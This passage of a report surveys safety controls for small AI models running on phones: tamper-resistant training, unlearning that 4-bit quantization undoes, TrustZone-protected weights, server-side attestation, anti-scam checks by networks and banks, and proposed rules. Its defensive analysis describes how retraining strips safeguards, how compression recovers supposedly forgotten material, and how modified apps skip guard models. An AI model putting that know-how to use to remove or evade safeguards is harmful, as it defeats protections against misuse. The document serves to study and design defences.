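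Other researchers try to make a finished model resist later changes. During training, they repeatedly simulate someone retraining the model to remove its safeguards, then adjust the weights to make the safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that safeguards in an 8-billion-parameter model survived hundreds of steps of retraining, though the model lost some general ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the test could make such protection fail.

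Compression may also undo changes that developers make after the main training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied methods that make a model forget particular texts while keeping it useful. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten material on average before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression.

Compression rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of levels, which can erase small changes. If the levels are 0.1 apart and training a model to forget something moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. Training a model to resist retraining might fail in the same way if it moves the weights only slightly, but this needs a direct test.

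### Putting the model in a protected part of the processor

Most phone processors can run a small, separate system alongside Android, in memory that Android can't read. Arm's version is called TrustZone. Phones already use such systems for jobs like checking fingerprints. To protect a model this way, the app stores it encrypted, and the separate system decrypts it, runs it and returns only the answer. The phone's owner then can't copy or alter the weights, even with full control of Android, unless they find a flaw in the separate system.

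Protecting small models adds little overhead. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) ran image-recognition models partly or wholly in TrustZone, with an overhead of up to 10%. Language models are harder to protect because the protected area often has only tens of megabytes of memory. A simple design has to take more memory from Android and decrypt the whole model before it can answer. *TZ-LLM* prepares each part of the model while the processor is working on an earlier one. Compared with the simple design, this reduced the wait for the first token by up to 90.9% and made the rest of the answer up to 23.2% faster. These figures don't show how much slower the system is than an unprotected model.

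Protecting a model doesn't reduce the memory its weights need, so a protected 1.7 GB model would take up most or all of the free memory on Okenla and colleagues' 6 GB phone. An ordinary app developer also can't install software in TrustZone without the phone maker's cooperation. Even then, someone modifying the app could add an unprotected open-weight model and use that instead. This kind of hardware is therefore more useful for keeping a company's model secret than for preventing misuse.

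### How a server checks attestation

Suppose a health assistant app gets its answers from the developer's server, and the developer wants to block modified copies of the app. The server sends the app a random number that it will accept only once. The app passes this number to Google's Play Integrity service, which examines the app and the phone and returns a protected verdict containing the same number. The server checks that the number matches, so nobody can reuse an old verdict. It also checks that the app has the developer's signing certificate and that the phone's system appears unaltered. If all three checks pass, the server answers the user's question.

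This works only because the server makes the decision. In a fully offline app, the code that reads the verdict is on the phone, so whoever modifies the app can change that code to accept any result.

A developer could require attestation only once, when the app downloads its model. But the user could then copy the file to another app, unless the server had encrypted it for the phone's protected hardware. Even encryption would achieve little for an open-weight model, because the user could download the weights elsewhere.

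Attestation also shuts out honest users. Uncertified phones fail the standard check, and so do most phones with alternative versions of Android, even when those versions are more secure than the original. A genuine app received on a memory card can pass the certificate check but fail a separate check that the user got it from Google Play.

The strictest level of the check can favor phones with older software. According to Google's developer documentation, phones with Android 13 or later need a security update from the past year to pass, while phones with Android 12 or older only have to prove that they started with an unaltered system. An Android 12 phone that got its last security update in 2022 may therefore pass, while an Android 13 phone whose last one was 13 months ago fails. Many Android 13 phones could start failing in 2027, a year after Google's fixes for that version ended.

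A check that only asks whether the firmware is the maker's own could also approve infected firmware like Alldocube's.

A sensible developer would use attestation to protect expensive or risky features and leave basic ones open to everyone. The health assistant, for example, might limit cloud requests from a suspicious phone but still answer questions about severe bleeding.

### Stopping the fraud after the model has written the message

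In the earlier example of a message that poses as a bank to steal a mobile-money PIN, the fraudster still has to deliver the message and collect the money after a model writes it. Other companies can interfere with both steps.

Google Messages uses models on the recipient's phone to move suspected scams to the spam folder or show a warning. In India, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, it has also warned users about links from unknown senders and blocked messages with links from suspicious senders. Google said in 2024 that its filters protected users from 2 billion suspicious messages a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many people would have lost money without them. The checks don't cover scams sent through WhatsApp or other apps.

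Phone companies can check who is sending a text. In Singapore, organisations must register the sender names they use in texts, and networks label messages from unregistered names as likely scams. The country's media regulator reported that text message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, after the registry opened as a voluntary scheme.

The registry probably wasn't the only reason for the decline. The last quarter of 2021 included an unusually large wave of fake bank messages, and banks stopped putting links in their texts soon afterwards. Fraudsters also moved elsewhere. Police recorded 31,728 scams of all kinds in 2022, up from 23,933 in 2021. The registry can't stop texts sent from fake phone masts.

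Banks and mobile-money operators can act even if the message gets through. In Mozambique, criminals were taking over phone numbers to receive banks' security codes, so banks began asking phone companies whether a customer's SIM card had recently been replaced and blocked the transaction if it had. Assolini and Tenreiro (2019), in an article for Securelist, reported that this kind of fraud then fell sharply, though there was no comparison group. The check doesn't stop victims from sending money themselves, but it works with any phone, including those too cheap to run an AI model.

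To guard against a stolen PIN, an operator could delay the first large payment from a new phone or show the recipient's name before the customer confirms. Delays can hurt honest people who need to pay for medicine or send money to family, so operators should delay only unusual payments and offer a quick way to get help. No one seems to have measured how well any of these checks work against AI-written scams. They should work about as well as before if AI only improves the wording, but AI could overwhelm them if it greatly increases the number of scams.

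### What should phone makers and model publishers have to do?

Governments could make some controls compulsory. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain plans a law requiring both companies to block nude images on children's phones. Child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it amounts to scanning. The government had said in June that it was ready to change the law if necessary, according to *A spy in your pocket?* (Castro, 2026).

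A block in the operating system could cover pictures from a modified AI app, which today's optional warnings don't. Android would have to check images without a request from the app, which is more intrusive. A block that runs entirely on the phone and reports nothing is the easiest to justify, but adults might have to prove their age to turn it off. Lawmakers would also need to decide what happens on old and uncertified phones, or children with the cheapest devices could get the least protection.

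Phone makers could also provide a shared guard model for text, so that each app wouldn't need its own. This would save memory, and Google could correct the model centrally. It would help honest developers most, since a modified app could avoid it as easily as it can avoid SafetyCore.

Rules for model publishers mostly target much larger models. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is:

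training calculations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold. Treating such a model like a frontier system would be excessive. A more useful, modest rule would be that publishers should test the compressed builds they release and report refusals, false refusals and the languages covered. This would cost little and help honest developers avoid builds that no longer refuse harmful requests, but it wouldn't bind anonymous people who make their own.

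### How the controls compare

The table assumes a phone with 4 to 6 GB of memory.

| Control | Fits on the phone? | Works offline? | Survives a modified app? | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 15 million parameters | Yes | Yes | No | Little evidence about false alarms |
| Guard with 0.3 to 1 billion parameters | Usually with 6 GB; tight with 4 GB | Yes | No | Many false alarms, often more outside English |
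| Guard for phone agents | Smaller version only, with 6 GB | Yes | No | The larger version interrupted about one harmless task in seven |
| Android's nudity warnings | Yes, even with 2 GB | Yes | Yes for pictures received in Google Messages; no inside a modified AI app | Small, since adults can view the picture anyway |
| Filtered training data | Yes, with no extra memory | Yes | Yes, unless somebody replaces the model | No loss of other abilities in tests |
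| Training to resist changes | Yes, with no extra memory | Yes | Yes, unless somebody replaces or successfully retrains the model | Some loss of general ability |
| Protected hardware | Small models only, with the phone maker's help | Yes | The model does, but the app can use another | Slower answers and less free memory |
| Attestation | Yes | No | Yes, if a server makes the decision | Excludes many uncertified, old and alternative phones |
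| Checks by phone networks, banks and mobile-money operators | Yes, they run elsewhere | The phone's AI can be offline; the fraud can't | Yes | Some delayed messages and payments |
| Compulsory image blocking on children's phones | Probably | Yes | Yes, if Android checks every image | Privacy concerns and possible age checks |
| Required tests of official builds | Yes, with no extra memory | Yes | No | Almost none |
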